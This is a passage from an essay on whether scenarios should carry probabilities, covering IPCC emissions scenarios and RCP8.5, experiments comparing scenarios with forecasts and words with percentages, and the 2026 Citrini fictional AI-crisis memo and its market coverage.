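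The second and third difficulties concern physics, and they didn't stop scientists from estimating probabilities. The same IPCC assessment describes an increasing tendency to do so for climate sensitivity. The stronger argument against assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios is that emissions depend on what people choose, including people who read the IPCC's reports. But SRES left out new climate policies, so a probability for one of its scenarios would assume that governments take no further action on climate. That assumption largely removes the problem of governments reacting to the forecast, though it makes the probability less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen, since governments may well act.

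Barrie Pittock, Roger Jones and Chris Mitchell sided with Schneider in a September 2001 letter to *Nature*, "Probabilities will help us plan for climate change". They argued that without probabilities, engineers and planners would have to delay decisions or gamble. Suppose the port city needs a new sea wall. According to Hulme, the likely rise in sea level over the century was between 9 and 88 centimetres. A wall built for 88 centimetres might waste a great deal of money, and one built for 30 might fail. Engineers who know the chance of a rise above 60 centimetres can compare the cost of a higher wall with the damage it would prevent.

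As a compromise, Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme argued in 2004 that nobody could meaningfully assign a probability to a single scenario, but that people could judge whether one was more likely than another if each stood for a cluster of similar futures. This is closer to assigning probabilities than it seems. Anyone who can say how many times more likely each cluster is than the next can calculate a probability for each, given the chance that the future falls outside all of them. Lempert and colleagues, including Nakicenovic, proposed avoiding the problem by looking for policies that work across many scenarios.

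Webster and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) pointed out that both sides' approaches need a judgement about likelihood at some point, and that the dispute was over who should make it and when. Experts can make it before they publish, or leave it to politicians and the public. The MIT group thought experts should make it, partly because formal methods can reduce the biases that affect everyone's judgement.

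### Putting numbers on the range

The climate scientists Wigley and Raper (2001) soon found that they couldn't interpret the IPCC's warming range without weights. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, they quoted the IPCC's refusal to name a most likely scenario and "therefore" assumed that the 35 scenarios they used were equally likely, the assumption Schneider had expected users to make.

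They then estimated probabilities for four other uncertain quantities: climate sensitivity, the carbon cycle, the cooling effect of particles in the air, and how quickly the ocean absorbs heat. They divided the range for climate sensitivity into 25 equally likely parts and the other three into five parts each. Running a simple climate model for every combination of these with the 35 emissions scenarios took 35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 109,375, simulations. These gave a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C, with a median of about 3.1°C. There was only a 0.6% chance of warming above the IPCC's upper limit of 5.8°C and a 1.7% chance of warming below its lower limit of 1.4°C.

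The ends of the range are unlikely because they require several factors to all push warming up or all push it down. A range without probabilities doesn't show this, and a reader could easily assume that 5.8°C was as likely as 3°C.

Wigley and Raper tested a different distribution for climate sensitivity and found that it changed their results little. They report no similar test of the scenario weights, although they found that uncertainty about emissions affected warming about as much as uncertainty about climate sensitivity. They did say that the equal likelihood of the scenarios needed further investigation. For example, they thought the highest scenarios might be too high, because governments would probably act against the ozone pollution those scenarios implied.

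MIT researchers estimated the probabilities of different emissions directly. John Reilly and colleagues gave a 90% range of 1.1 to 4.5°C for warming. Webster and colleagues simulated 10,000 emissions paths, used them to produce a low, a median and a high scenario, and ran those three and the six main SRES scenarios through the same climate model.

| Source | Treatment of emissions | Warming, 1990–2100 |
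|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2001 | All SRES scenarios, no probabilities | 1.4–5.8°C |
| Wigley and Raper | 35 SRES scenarios, equally likely | 1.7–4.9°C (90% range) |
| Reilly and colleagues | Estimated probabilities | 1.1–4.5°C (90% range) |
| Webster and colleagues | Low and high scenarios with a 95% chance that emissions fall between them | 0.9–4.0°C |
| Same MIT model | Six main SRES scenarios | 1.3–3.6°C |

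The ranges in the last two rows would be wider if they included uncertainty about the climate itself, so Webster and colleagues warn that 0.9–4.0°C is not a 95% range for warming.

Their comparison also uncovered an assumption that SRES readers could easily miss. Four of the six SRES scenarios had carbon dioxide emissions well below the MIT median in 2100, but five of the six had at least as much warming as the MIT median of 2.2°C. This was mainly because all six assumed that governments would cut sulphur dioxide pollution, which cools the planet, so that sulphur emissions fell steadily after about 2040. Webster and colleagues thought that governments might lack the will or the ability to do this, and allowed for sulphur emissions that kept rising. By putting the cuts in every scenario, the SRES team in effect gave them a probability of 100% and left readers no alternative for comparison.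 The assumption may turn out to be right, as China has since cut its sulphur emissions sharply.

The MIT probabilities had weaknesses too. The estimates of economic growth and energy efficiency came from five economists, whose views the team weighted equally. All five worked with the MIT programme, and two were authors of the study. Their combined median for China's initial economic growth was 5.2% a year, with a 95% range from 1.7% to 8.5%. According to official statistics, China's economy grew by about 10% a year in the 2000s, which is above that range.

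The MIT group later dealt with the objection about human choice by estimating two sets of probabilities for warming, one without climate policy and one with a strict cap on emissions (Webster et al., 2003). In preliminary results, mean warming from 1990 to 2100 was 2.5°C without a policy (95% range 0.9 to 5.3°C) and 1.6°C with the cap (0.7 to 3.2°C). Governments can use these figures without anyone predicting what governments will do. The two ranges overlap considerably, so a strict policy in a sensitive climate could still bring more warming than no policy in a less sensitive one.

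The chapter *Uncertainty ranges for the IPCC SRES scenarios* (2007), from a thesis by the Dutch researcher Detlef van Vuuren, combines the two approaches by keeping the storylines unweighted but estimating a probability distribution for emissions within each one. Readers can see how much emissions might vary in a world like A1, but they still have to decide how likely that world is.

### RCP8.5 becomes the default

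For its fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, the IPCC used four new pathways, each named for its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra heat trapped by human influence on the atmosphere, in watts per square metre. Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* explains that the developers of RCP8.5, the highest pathway, meant it as a very high case, at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. They wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the scenarios.

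A scenario at the 90th percentile of published emissions scenarios doesn't necessarily have a 10% chance of being exceeded, because its rank depends on which scenarios modellers chose to publish. If they had published another hundred scenarios with little coal use, RCP8.5 would have ranked higher without becoming any less likely.

Many scientists and journalists nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Carbon Brief partly blames poor communication between energy modellers and climate modellers. RCP8.5 also assumed no climate policy, which many readers took to mean that it showed what would happen if nothing changed. The same mistake had been made earlier with IS92a and with A1FI, which Schenk and Lensink found one writer had treated as business as usual. IS92a was a middling scenario, but A1FI and RCP8.5 were at the top of their sets, so readers don't always adopt the middle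 scenario as the default.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would require coal use to increase about fivefold by 2100, while clean energy was getting cheaper and some countries had adopted climate policies. They considered warming of about 3°C by 2100 much more likely, and labelled the main scenarios with terms such as "highly unlikely" and "likely". These labels were rough probabilities, which SRES had refused to give twenty years earlier.

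One critic, the climate scientist Michael Mann, complained in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. This is a fair worry about how people use a forecast, but it is not evidence that the forecast is wrong. Another critic, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, wrote on the blog RealClimate that he was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think this would achieve much.

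In August 2020, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 as the most appropriate pathway for assessing impacts up to 2050, according to the press article *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020). Their main evidence was that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's total, as ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming* (2020) reports.

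Emissions scenarios usually differ little in their first years and diverge later, so this close match in 2020 would be fairly likely even if the world were heading for a much lower path. It provides almost no evidence about whether coal use will increase fivefold by 2100. The same summary puts emissions between 2030 and 2050 between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, which would make RCP8.5 an upper limit for those decades.

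Their better argument is that thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks could release carbon that the models leave out, so the atmosphere could end up closer to RCP8.5 than human emissions alone would suggest. RCP8.5 can therefore refer either to futures in which people emit as much as the scenario assumes or to futures in which the atmosphere ends up with as much carbon dioxide as it assumes. The second kind is more probable because there are more ways to reach it. Hausfather and Peters were mainly talking about emissions, so the two sides were partly arguing about different events.

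### Estimating how likely the scenarios are

A survey published in 2019 asked experts about emissions in 2100, with and without new climate policy. The experts compared ranges of emissions in pairs and judged which was more likely and by how much, rather than stating probabilities directly. If an expert thinks a middle range is twice as likely as a low one, and the low one three times as likely as a high one, the ratios are 6 to 3 to 1 and the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The experts disagreed widely, but they clearly did not think that all parts of the range were equally likely. The survey counts against reading "equally valid" as "equally likely", though the wide disagreement also supports the SRES team's view that experts would not have agreed on a single set of weights.

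Other researchers have estimated probabilities from past trends. In 2017, Adrian Raftery and colleagues fitted a statistical model to past data on population, income per person and the carbon emitted for each dollar of output, and projected all three to 2100. Their median estimate of warming was 3.2°C, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 4.9°C. They did not try to imagine new worlds like those in the SRES storylines, so their method would miss the sort of break with the past that scenario planners care about. Readers can still use it to judge how far a scenario lies from recent trends.

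### How the IPCC now words likelihood

In 2007 the IPCC still defined scenarios as plausible descriptions "without ascribed likelihoods". By then it was giving probabilities for the effects of each scenario, and it still does. The physical science report in its sixth assessment (2021) gives a "very likely" range, meaning a chance of at least 90%, for average warming in 2081–2100 above the 1850–1900 level. The range is 2.1 to 3.5°C in a medium scenario called SSP2-4.5, and 3.3 to 5.7°C in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. These ranges help estimate the last term in Schneider's sum, but the probabilities of the scenarios are still missing.

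"Very likely between 3.3 and 5.7°C" describes what would happen if emissions followed SSP5-8.5. Readers can easily overlook that condition and think the IPCC is forecasting catastrophic warming with 90% confidence.

The IPCC no longer avoids the question of likelihood completely. The 2021 report does not assess how likely or feasible each scenario is, but it notes that researchers have questioned the plausibility of the highest ones because of changes in the energy sector. It keeps those scenarios partly because strong carbon feedbacks could produce similar concentrations from lower emissions. The 2023 synthesis report states that very high emissions scenarios have become less likely but cannot be ruled out. "Less likely" is a claim about probability, but the report gives neither the starting probability nor the size of the change, so the phrase could describe a fall from 20% to 10% or from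 2% to 0.1%.

### The highest path in CMIP7

Climate modelling groups run the same scenarios through their models in rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) so that they can compare the results, which the IPCC uses. Van Vuuren and colleagues led the design of the scenarios for the seventh round, CMIP7, and in 2025 put out for review a proposal with seven scenarios, from "High" to "Very Low". The new highest scenario, "High", has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, which the designers consider implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have recently grown more slowly. "High" represents the highest emissions they consider plausible, in a world that abandons its current climate policies.

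The designers thus used a judgement about likelihood to decide where the range of scenarios should end. Cheaper solar panels make enormous coal use less probable but still possible, and a reader cannot tell whether the cut-off for "implausible" was 5% or 0.1%. The difference matters to an engineer designing a dam or nuclear plant to withstand rare events, who might want to plan for a one in a hundred chance of higher emissions.

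Dropping the old path improves the set for most other users. If people again treat the highest scenario as business as usual, it will at least be one that its designers consider possible if policies are reversed. But the designers gave none of the seven scenarios a probability, so anyone who wants to weigh "High" against "Medium" has to estimate the odds themselves.

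## What experiments show about scenarios with and without numbers

Planners who withhold probabilities expect that numbers would draw attention to the likeliest scenario and give a guess false authority. They also expect contrasting stories to make people less sure of themselves. Forecasters who ask for probabilities expect readers without them to make up their own, and to overestimate the probability of a vivid story. Researchers can test these predictions, but *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) calls experiments on scenario planning "extremely rare".

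Many people who study organisations doubt that a laboratory can reproduce real planning. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that simplified conditions remove the complexity that determines how organisations respond. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that medical researchers test two treatments separately even when they expect them to work better together, and that researchers can test parts of the scenario method the same way. They also cite a count of 23 ways to create scenarios, so a result for one may not hold for the others.

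### Choosing with scenarios or with forecasts

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. Everyone used software that encouraged them to explore many strategies, but one group's version had forecasts and the other's had scenarios. Under the project plan, a Center for Research on Environmental Decisions document also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, participants would set catch limits for a hypothetical fishery, knowing that scientists disagreed about how large a catch it could sustain. The forecast version would give best-estimate probabilities, and the other would give alternative scenarios.

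The two groups explored the options in similar ways but chose differently. People with scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a robust strategy, one that performed well across the full range of uncertainties, apparently mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This supports the planners' claim that scenarios make people take unpleasant possibilities seriously. The researchers had also predicted that scenarios would help people find a good adaptive strategy beyond their initial options. Since both groups explored similarly, the benefit seems to have come from how people chose rather than how widely they searched.

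A robust choice isn't always the better one. If fast AI progress is unlikely enough, preparing heavily costs the government more on average than waiting. A forecaster could accept the result of the fisheries experiment but still argue that the scenario group gave the worst case too much weight. The experiment, as planned, also changed two things at once, because the group that received scenarios did not receive probabilities. A third group that received both would have shown which change mattered.

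Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, studied how people use several forecasts that come without weights. In their task, adapted from earlier research, participants manage a Red Cross budget for protecting alpacas in Peru from the cold. Sending blankets costs $1,000 a night. If a participant sends none and the temperature falls below freezing, the loss is $5,000, so blankets are worth sending when the chance of freezing is at least 20%.

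Suppose three forecasts put that chance at 5%, 15% and 25%. Someone who treats them as equally likely uses the average, 15%, and sends nothing. Someone who guards against the most pessimistic forecast sends blankets, because at 25% sending nothing costs $1,250 on average. When the forecasts in the experiments were spread evenly, participants leaned towards the pessimistic one. When most forecasts were near one end of the range, participants mainly followed that cluster and sometimes discounted the outlier, though they remained somewhat cautious on average.

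Planners would have predicted the caution, but the effect of clustering supports forecasters. It suggests that adding slow stories to a set could make fast progress look less likely, even if the planners say they have assigned no weights. Sarma and colleagues also tested a chart that hides any clustering by showing only the outer limits of the forecasts, but the number of stories in a set is harder to hide.

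### Whether scenarios reduce overconfidence

People usually give ranges that are too narrow, and planners hope that contrasting scenarios will widen them. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes two early experiments that reached opposite conclusions. In the first (Schoemaker, 1993), MBA students forecast quantities related to strategic issues they had chosen, such as a company's market share, and widened their ranges after using scenarios. In the second (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), psychology undergraduates made forecasts covering five decades for quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

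Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because he asked them again. His students also knew more about their subjects than the undergraduates did, which Phadnis and colleagues suggest as another explanation. The results don't directly contradict each other, since one study measured the width of a range and the other measured how confident people felt about a single figure.

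Phadnis and colleagues studied experts instead of students, in workshops they ran for three American transport agencies that had to choose investments for the next 30 years. The participants included freight company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each expert answered a questionnaire before seeing any scenario, again after a morning on one randomly assigned scenario, and a third time after an afternoon session on all the scenarios.

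The scenarios did not change the experts' overall confidence. After the workshop at a state transport department, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of 343 judgements about 16 investments, but the distribution of confidence levels stayed about the same. At an ocean port, 69% of the judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. These results count against both the hope that scenarios will make overconfident people doubt themselves and the worry that stories make people surer.

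Individual experts at the port did change their judgements after the morning session, and the changes tended to match their group's scenario. Overall, 47% of the changes favoured the investment, but the share was 63% for investments the group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. A single scenario therefore shifts people's judgements towards the plans that suit it, which is a reason to show them several, or at least to tell them how probable the one scenario is.

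Scenarios had the least effect on people who were already certain, the group planners most want to reach. In both workshops, experts changed about 36% of the judgements they had been most certain about, compared with 56% of all judgements at the transport department and 71% at the port. Part of this gap may come from the questionnaire, because someone who is already completely certain cannot become more certain.

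The results of the third workshop, at a federal agency, are more encouraging for planners. Twenty-seven experts answered how the agency should invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure, with four options that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later use. Before the workshop, 65% of the answers favoured specific projects, the least flexible option. Afterwards 50% did, and support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

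This evidence is weaker than the size of the change suggests. The workshops had no control group, so talking with other experts for a day might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The statistical test treated 351 answers as independent, although they came from 27 people who answered 13 questions each. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible, and after a day spent on uncertainty the experts may have guessed which answer the organisers preferred.

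### Best cases and worst cases

Companies often ask for optimistic and pessimistic scenarios alongside sales figures. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this practice with 68 business students taking a forecasting course. The students saw 20 weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's demand, and divided a production capacity of 750 units among the products. One group saw only the sales figures. A second also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read stronger versions of both.

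The researchers generated the sales figures by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The students with scenarios made significantly worse forecasts and production decisions. For comparison, a commercial forecasting program had an average error of 10.7 units, and the best possible production plan would have sold 696. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the program's and made everyone use the full capacity, the three groups no longer differed significantly, so the worse decisions seem to have come from the worse forecasts.

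The scenarios appear to have made forecasts worse by reinforcing a common tendency to give too much weight to the latest figure in a series. When the last week's sales of a product with little noise were 10 units above average, students without scenarios tended to forecast about 11 units too many, and students with scenarios about 15. Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest figure and discounted the other. If so, this is a problem for planners, who count on an opposing scenario to make people question the first one.

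The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Each student estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5% of the forecast, and the researchers used this to calculate how much variation the student expected. Students in all three groups expected far too little variation, and only 6 of the 408 estimates implied too much. Students who had read scenarios still rated them as useful for forecasting, at about 4.3 out of 5. Planners often defend their method by citing clients' experience, but satisfied clients may have made worse forecasts than they would have without the scenarios.

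The experiment is a hard test for scenarios because its scenarios contained nothing useful for forecasting. The mild pessimistic scenario for one phone mentions a dispute with a supplier, but the dispute had no effect on the demand the researchers had generated, so any student who took it into account made a worse forecast. Planners normally use scenarios for distant questions on which past figures are a poor guide, not for next week's phone sales, so the result applies better to sales departments than to the Rolls-Royce team that wrote about 2040.

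The experiment also indirectly tested the effect of expressing likelihood in words. In the mild optimistic scenario for the phone, "it is possible" that demand will be slightly higher, while in the strong one the company will "strongly expect" even higher demand. Students given the mild scenarios and students given the strong ones made about equally accurate forecasts. With 22 or 23 students in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, and the scenarios differed in the size of the change in demand as well as in wording. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to turn the strength of a verbal argument into a quantity. If they are right, planners can't rely on phrases like "strongly expect" to show how seriously readers should take a scenario.

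*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two other experiments, in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that a particular scenario came true. Some participants read only that scenario, and others also read its opposite. The second scenario should have made no difference, since a forecast for a boom does not depend on what would happen in a slump. But people who read both gave more extreme forecasts, higher for a best case and lower for a worst case, and were more confident about them.

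This effect matters even to a government that uses probabilities, because it changes the estimated losses. Suppose the adviser would put the loss from modest preparation under fast progress at 60 billion after reading only the fast scenario, but at 75 billion after reading the slow one too. With middle progress at 35%, the probability of fast progress at which the government should switch to heavy preparation would fall from 21.5% to about 16%, although she had learned nothing about AI. The government could avoid this by having a different group estimate the losses for each scenario before anyone compares them. The transport workshops did this in their morning sessions, where each group judged the investments for its own scenario alone.

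More extreme forecasts may sometimes help. When a company uses its best and worst cases as the ends of a range, they widen what would probably have been too narrow. But Goodwin and colleagues' participants were also more confident, so people who give wider ranges don't necessarily feel less certain.

### Whether stories raise the probabilities people give

Schoemaker attributed the wider ranges in his study to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of the events alone. On this account, a detailed story about an extreme outcome makes the outcome seem more probable, so people extend their ranges to include it. The fallacy would then be correcting another bias, overconfidence. Morgan and Keith instead expected the same habit of thought to cause overconfidence, by making people forget the other routes to an outcome.

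Derbyshire and colleagues doubt Schoemaker's explanation. They point out that Phadnis and colleagues did not find the effect on confidence, and say that their own similar experiment did not reproduce Schoemaker's result either. They conclude that evidence is mounting against the idea that writing stories in scenario planning inflates probabilities.

The transport workshops are weak evidence for this conclusion. The experts read finished scenarios instead of writing their own. The questionnaires covered investments, not how probable any scenario was, so the stories could have made the scenarios seem much more probable without the researchers noticing. The failed replications make it less likely that scenarios reliably widen people's ranges, but they don't settle the forecasters' concern that a vivid scenario seems more probable than it should.

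Researchers could test that concern by asking people for probabilities before and after they write or read each story. Suppose the adviser starts with 50%, 35% and 15% for slow, middle and fast progress, which cover every case. If she gives 55%, 45% and 30% after working through the three stories, her total has risen to 130%. Researchers would know, without waiting for the outcome, that some of her estimates were too high.

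### Percentages and words

Some organisations tell analysts not to use numbers. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which provides military intelligence to the US government, stated in 2015 that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" in its reports. Critics of numbers in intelligence analysis, like scenario planners, complain that a percentage looks more rigorous than the judgement behind it and may encourage people to act too soon.

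Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested how people respond to chances stated in words or in percentages. Their participants were 407 people at two American military colleges, most of them officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free three hostages. Half saw the chances in words and half saw percentages. For example, one group read that analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected site, and the other read that they thought it 65% probable. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported the operation and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

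People were no readier to act when they saw percentages than when they saw words. Among the online participants, support was 0.45 points lower with percentages. In the larger military group, 208 people at the National War College, it was 0.10 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 199 people at the other college read only about the hostage raid. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while their willingness to wait was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages.

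This is good evidence against the claim that numbers encourage rash decisions, but people may not have read the words as the researchers intended. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people usually took "unlikely" to mean 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. The numerical version of the hostage story used 35%, 65% and 80% instead. Readers who understood the words in the usual way would therefore have seen a 59% chance of rescuing the hostages and a 16% chance of harming civilians, while readers of the percentages saw 52% and 35%. Some of the second group's extra caution may have come from reading about a riskier raid. That would still favour numbers, because readers who took "unlikely" to mean 16% would have misunderstood analysts who meant 35%.

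In the second experiment, participants gave the probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, using either percentages or a scale of seven terms from "remote" to "almost certain". Thirty had known answers, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The other five were forecasts, such as whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would be dead or out of the country within six months. The researchers converted all the answers to the same scale and calculated Brier scores.

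The people who used percentages did worse, by 14% among the military participants and 11% among the online ones. They gave more extreme answers, which Brier scores penalise heavily when they are wrong. In the military group, answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50% with percentages and 19 points with words. Under other interpretations of the words, the gap in scores shrank to between 6% and 8% for the military participants and between 4% and 5% for the online ones, but it remained statistically significant.

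Planners can cite this as evidence that asking people for exact probabilities makes them overconfident. But the weakest judges caused most of the problem, and the two methods did not differ significantly among participants who scored better than the median. Forecasters can reply that Brier scores would identify the weak judges, and that an hour of training noticeably reduced overconfidence in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. A planning team could also ask its members to choose one of seven probability ranges instead of an exact percentage. Most of the questions in the experiment were about facts, so the result may not apply to probabilities for 2040.

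Everyone in these two experiments used probabilities in some form, so Friedman and colleagues did not test what happens when planners leave them out. None of the experiments above showed two groups identical scenarios and gave probabilities to only one group. The government's table could be used for such a test, with one group's copy giving probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15% for slow, middle and fast progress. People who planned only for the most likely scenario would wait, those who minimised the expected loss would prepare modestly, and those who looked only at the worst case would prepare heavily. Planners who refuse probabilities would expect the numbers to make more people wait, while decision theorists would hope they make more people prepare modestly. The fisheries experiment suggests that many people in the group without numbers would prepare heavily.

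## When readers take one scenario for the forecast

Outside the laboratory, people who read scenarios without probabilities often pick one and treat it as the forecast, as many climate researchers did with RCP8.5. Even when a report doesn't mention likelihood, readers can infer it from a scenario's place in the set, its label, its date or its author's reputation, or get it from a careless headline.

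### The middle scenario and the baseline

Readers who see low, middle and high figures tend to take the middle one as the best estimate. For this reason, Schwartz warned planners in *The Art of the Long View* against ending up with three scenarios. The United Nations publishes low, medium and high population projections, which differ in how many children women are assumed to have. News reports usually give only the medium one, as in "the world's population will reach 9.7 billion in 2050".

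Readers are right to treat the UN's medium population projection as a forecast, because the UN now takes it from the middle of thousands of simulated paths. They go wrong if they also read the low and high variants as the ends of the likely range. In those variants, women in every country have half a child fewer or more than in the medium one, decade after decade. In 2022 the UN gave a 95% chance that the world would have between 8.9 and 12.4 billion people in 2100, and both variants end well outside that range.

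Taking the middle scenario for the forecast is a mistake when that scenario is unlikely. Suppose a government adviser thinks AI research will probably either stall or take off, and gives slow, middle and fast progress probabilities of 45%, 15% and 40%. A minister who sees the three scenarios without these probabilities and plans for the middle one has chosen the one the adviser thinks least likely.

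A label such as "baseline" or "reference" has a similar effect, partly because it has two meanings. Citi's *Wildcards* (2026) told investors that none of its nine disruptive scenarios was among the bank's base cases, meaning the futures the bank expected. The US Congressional Budget Office uses "baseline" for what would happen to the budget if current laws stayed in force, and warns that it is not a forecast. In 2012, large tax cuts were due to expire at the end of the year, so the baseline showed revenue rising steeply and deficits shrinking. In January 2013 Congress made most of the cuts permanent. Anyone who had read the baseline as a prediction would have expected far more tax revenue than the government was likely to collect.

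### A memo from June 2028

The other routes combined in one episode in February 2026. On 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) on the newsletter site Substack. James van Geelen, who founded the firm in 2023, wrote it with Alap Shah, who contributed the idea. In the preface, they call the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and say they hope it will prepare readers for "left tail risks", a finance term for unlikely but severe losses. The rest is a fictional memo, dated 30 June 2028, about the previous two years of crisis.

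In the story, AI agents become good enough for companies to replace white-collar staff and some of their software suppliers. Companies lay people off and spend part of the savings on more AI, which makes the next layoffs possible. In Citrini's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has grown while its total spending has fallen, so AI spending can keep growing in a recession. The people who lose their jobs are among the biggest spenders, and they cut back. Software companies then default on private loans, the life insurers that hold those loans get into trouble, and lenders begin to doubt even their safest mortgages. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak of October 2026.

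The exact date makes this look like a forecast, since a forecast needs a date before anyone can check it. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), a news report on the memo, had the headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". The date makes the story less probable, because the same crisis could arrive in 2027 or 2031. Citrini also invented news headlines about real companies such as ServiceNow and Mastercard, and credited some of the headlines to Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*.

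Readers had reasons to trust van Geelen. Fortune (2026) introduced him as the top finance writer on Substack and reported his claim that his portfolio had gained more than 200% since May 2023. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Citrini earned its following by spotting early investments in AI and weight-loss drugs. That record is evidence that van Geelen can pick shares, but it is much weaker evidence that he can foresee a recession, and no evidence for a recession he said he was not predicting.

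The memo also had no contrasting scenario beside it. Citi's nine wildcards point in different directions, and one theme is a revival of growth in Europe, so the set is hard to mistake for a single prediction. Shah wrote two further parts of a series, but the only alternative the memo works out in numbers is worse, with the mortgage market cracking and the S&P 500 falling by 57%, to about 3,500. The memo's displaced professionals end up driving for Uber or in other low-paid work. Without a story in which they find jobs that pay as well as their old ones, readers can easily take the crisis for a forecast.

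Some journalists then called the memo a prediction while acknowledging that it was fiction. International Business Times UK's headline, *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*, contradicts the memo's preface, although the article calls the memo "financial fiction". Lichtenberg also calls it fiction in his first sentence, then writes that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". Both outlets forgot the disclaimer because "predicts" is the usual verb for an analyst who writes about the future. Some coverage of AI 2027, a 2025 narrative that gives dates for AI developments, made the same mistake.

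### Did the memo move the market?

On Monday 23 February, the day after Citrini published, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 800 points, or less than 2%. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial technology newsletter, reports falls of 821 points for the Dow, 6.6% for the delivery company DoorDash, nearly 13% for IBM and 9% for the investment firm KKR. He says without qualification that Citrini's piece moved the Dow. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says more cautiously that the dip "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

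The economist Paul Krugman was also cautious, writing in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo "may have played a role" and that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. Investors had other reasons to sell, because the Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, he had responded with new ones, and they were worried that he might attack Iran. It is easier to believe that the memo hurt the shares of DoorDash and KKR, which both come to harm in it, than that it moved the whole market.

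Even if the memo did cause the fall, investors need not have taken it for a forecast. Suppose they think the crisis would cut share values by 38%. If the memo raises their estimate of the crisis's probability from 2% to 7%, shares should lose about 5% of 38%, or 1.9%. An investor who believed the preface, and concluded only that she had been neglecting an unlikely disaster, would therefore have had reason to sell. The fall doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. Krugman doubted that such a change was justified, because the memo contained no new facts.

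He compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which sounded like news of a Martian invasion and, in his account, panicked thousands of Americans despite occasional reminders that it was a play. Media historians have argued that newspapers exaggerated that panic. The press could also have exaggerated the memo's role in the "Citrini selloff", since a fictional memo that moves Wall Street makes a better story than a tariff dispute.

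### Arguing with a story

Flight (2026) replied for the trading firm Citadel Securities on 24 February in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. He joked that economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead, yet a hypothetical scenario on Substack could apparently reveal the future of work "with significant certainty". Citrini had not claimed such certainty about the crisis, so the joke is about how readers interpreted the memo.

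His arguments are of two kinds, and the first is about likelihood. Job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and surveys showed that daily use of AI at work was stable. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If companies rushed to automate, they would bid up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. Citadel Securities (2026) ends by listing what a lasting slump would require: much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, hardly any new investment, and no limit on computing power. If each of these had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

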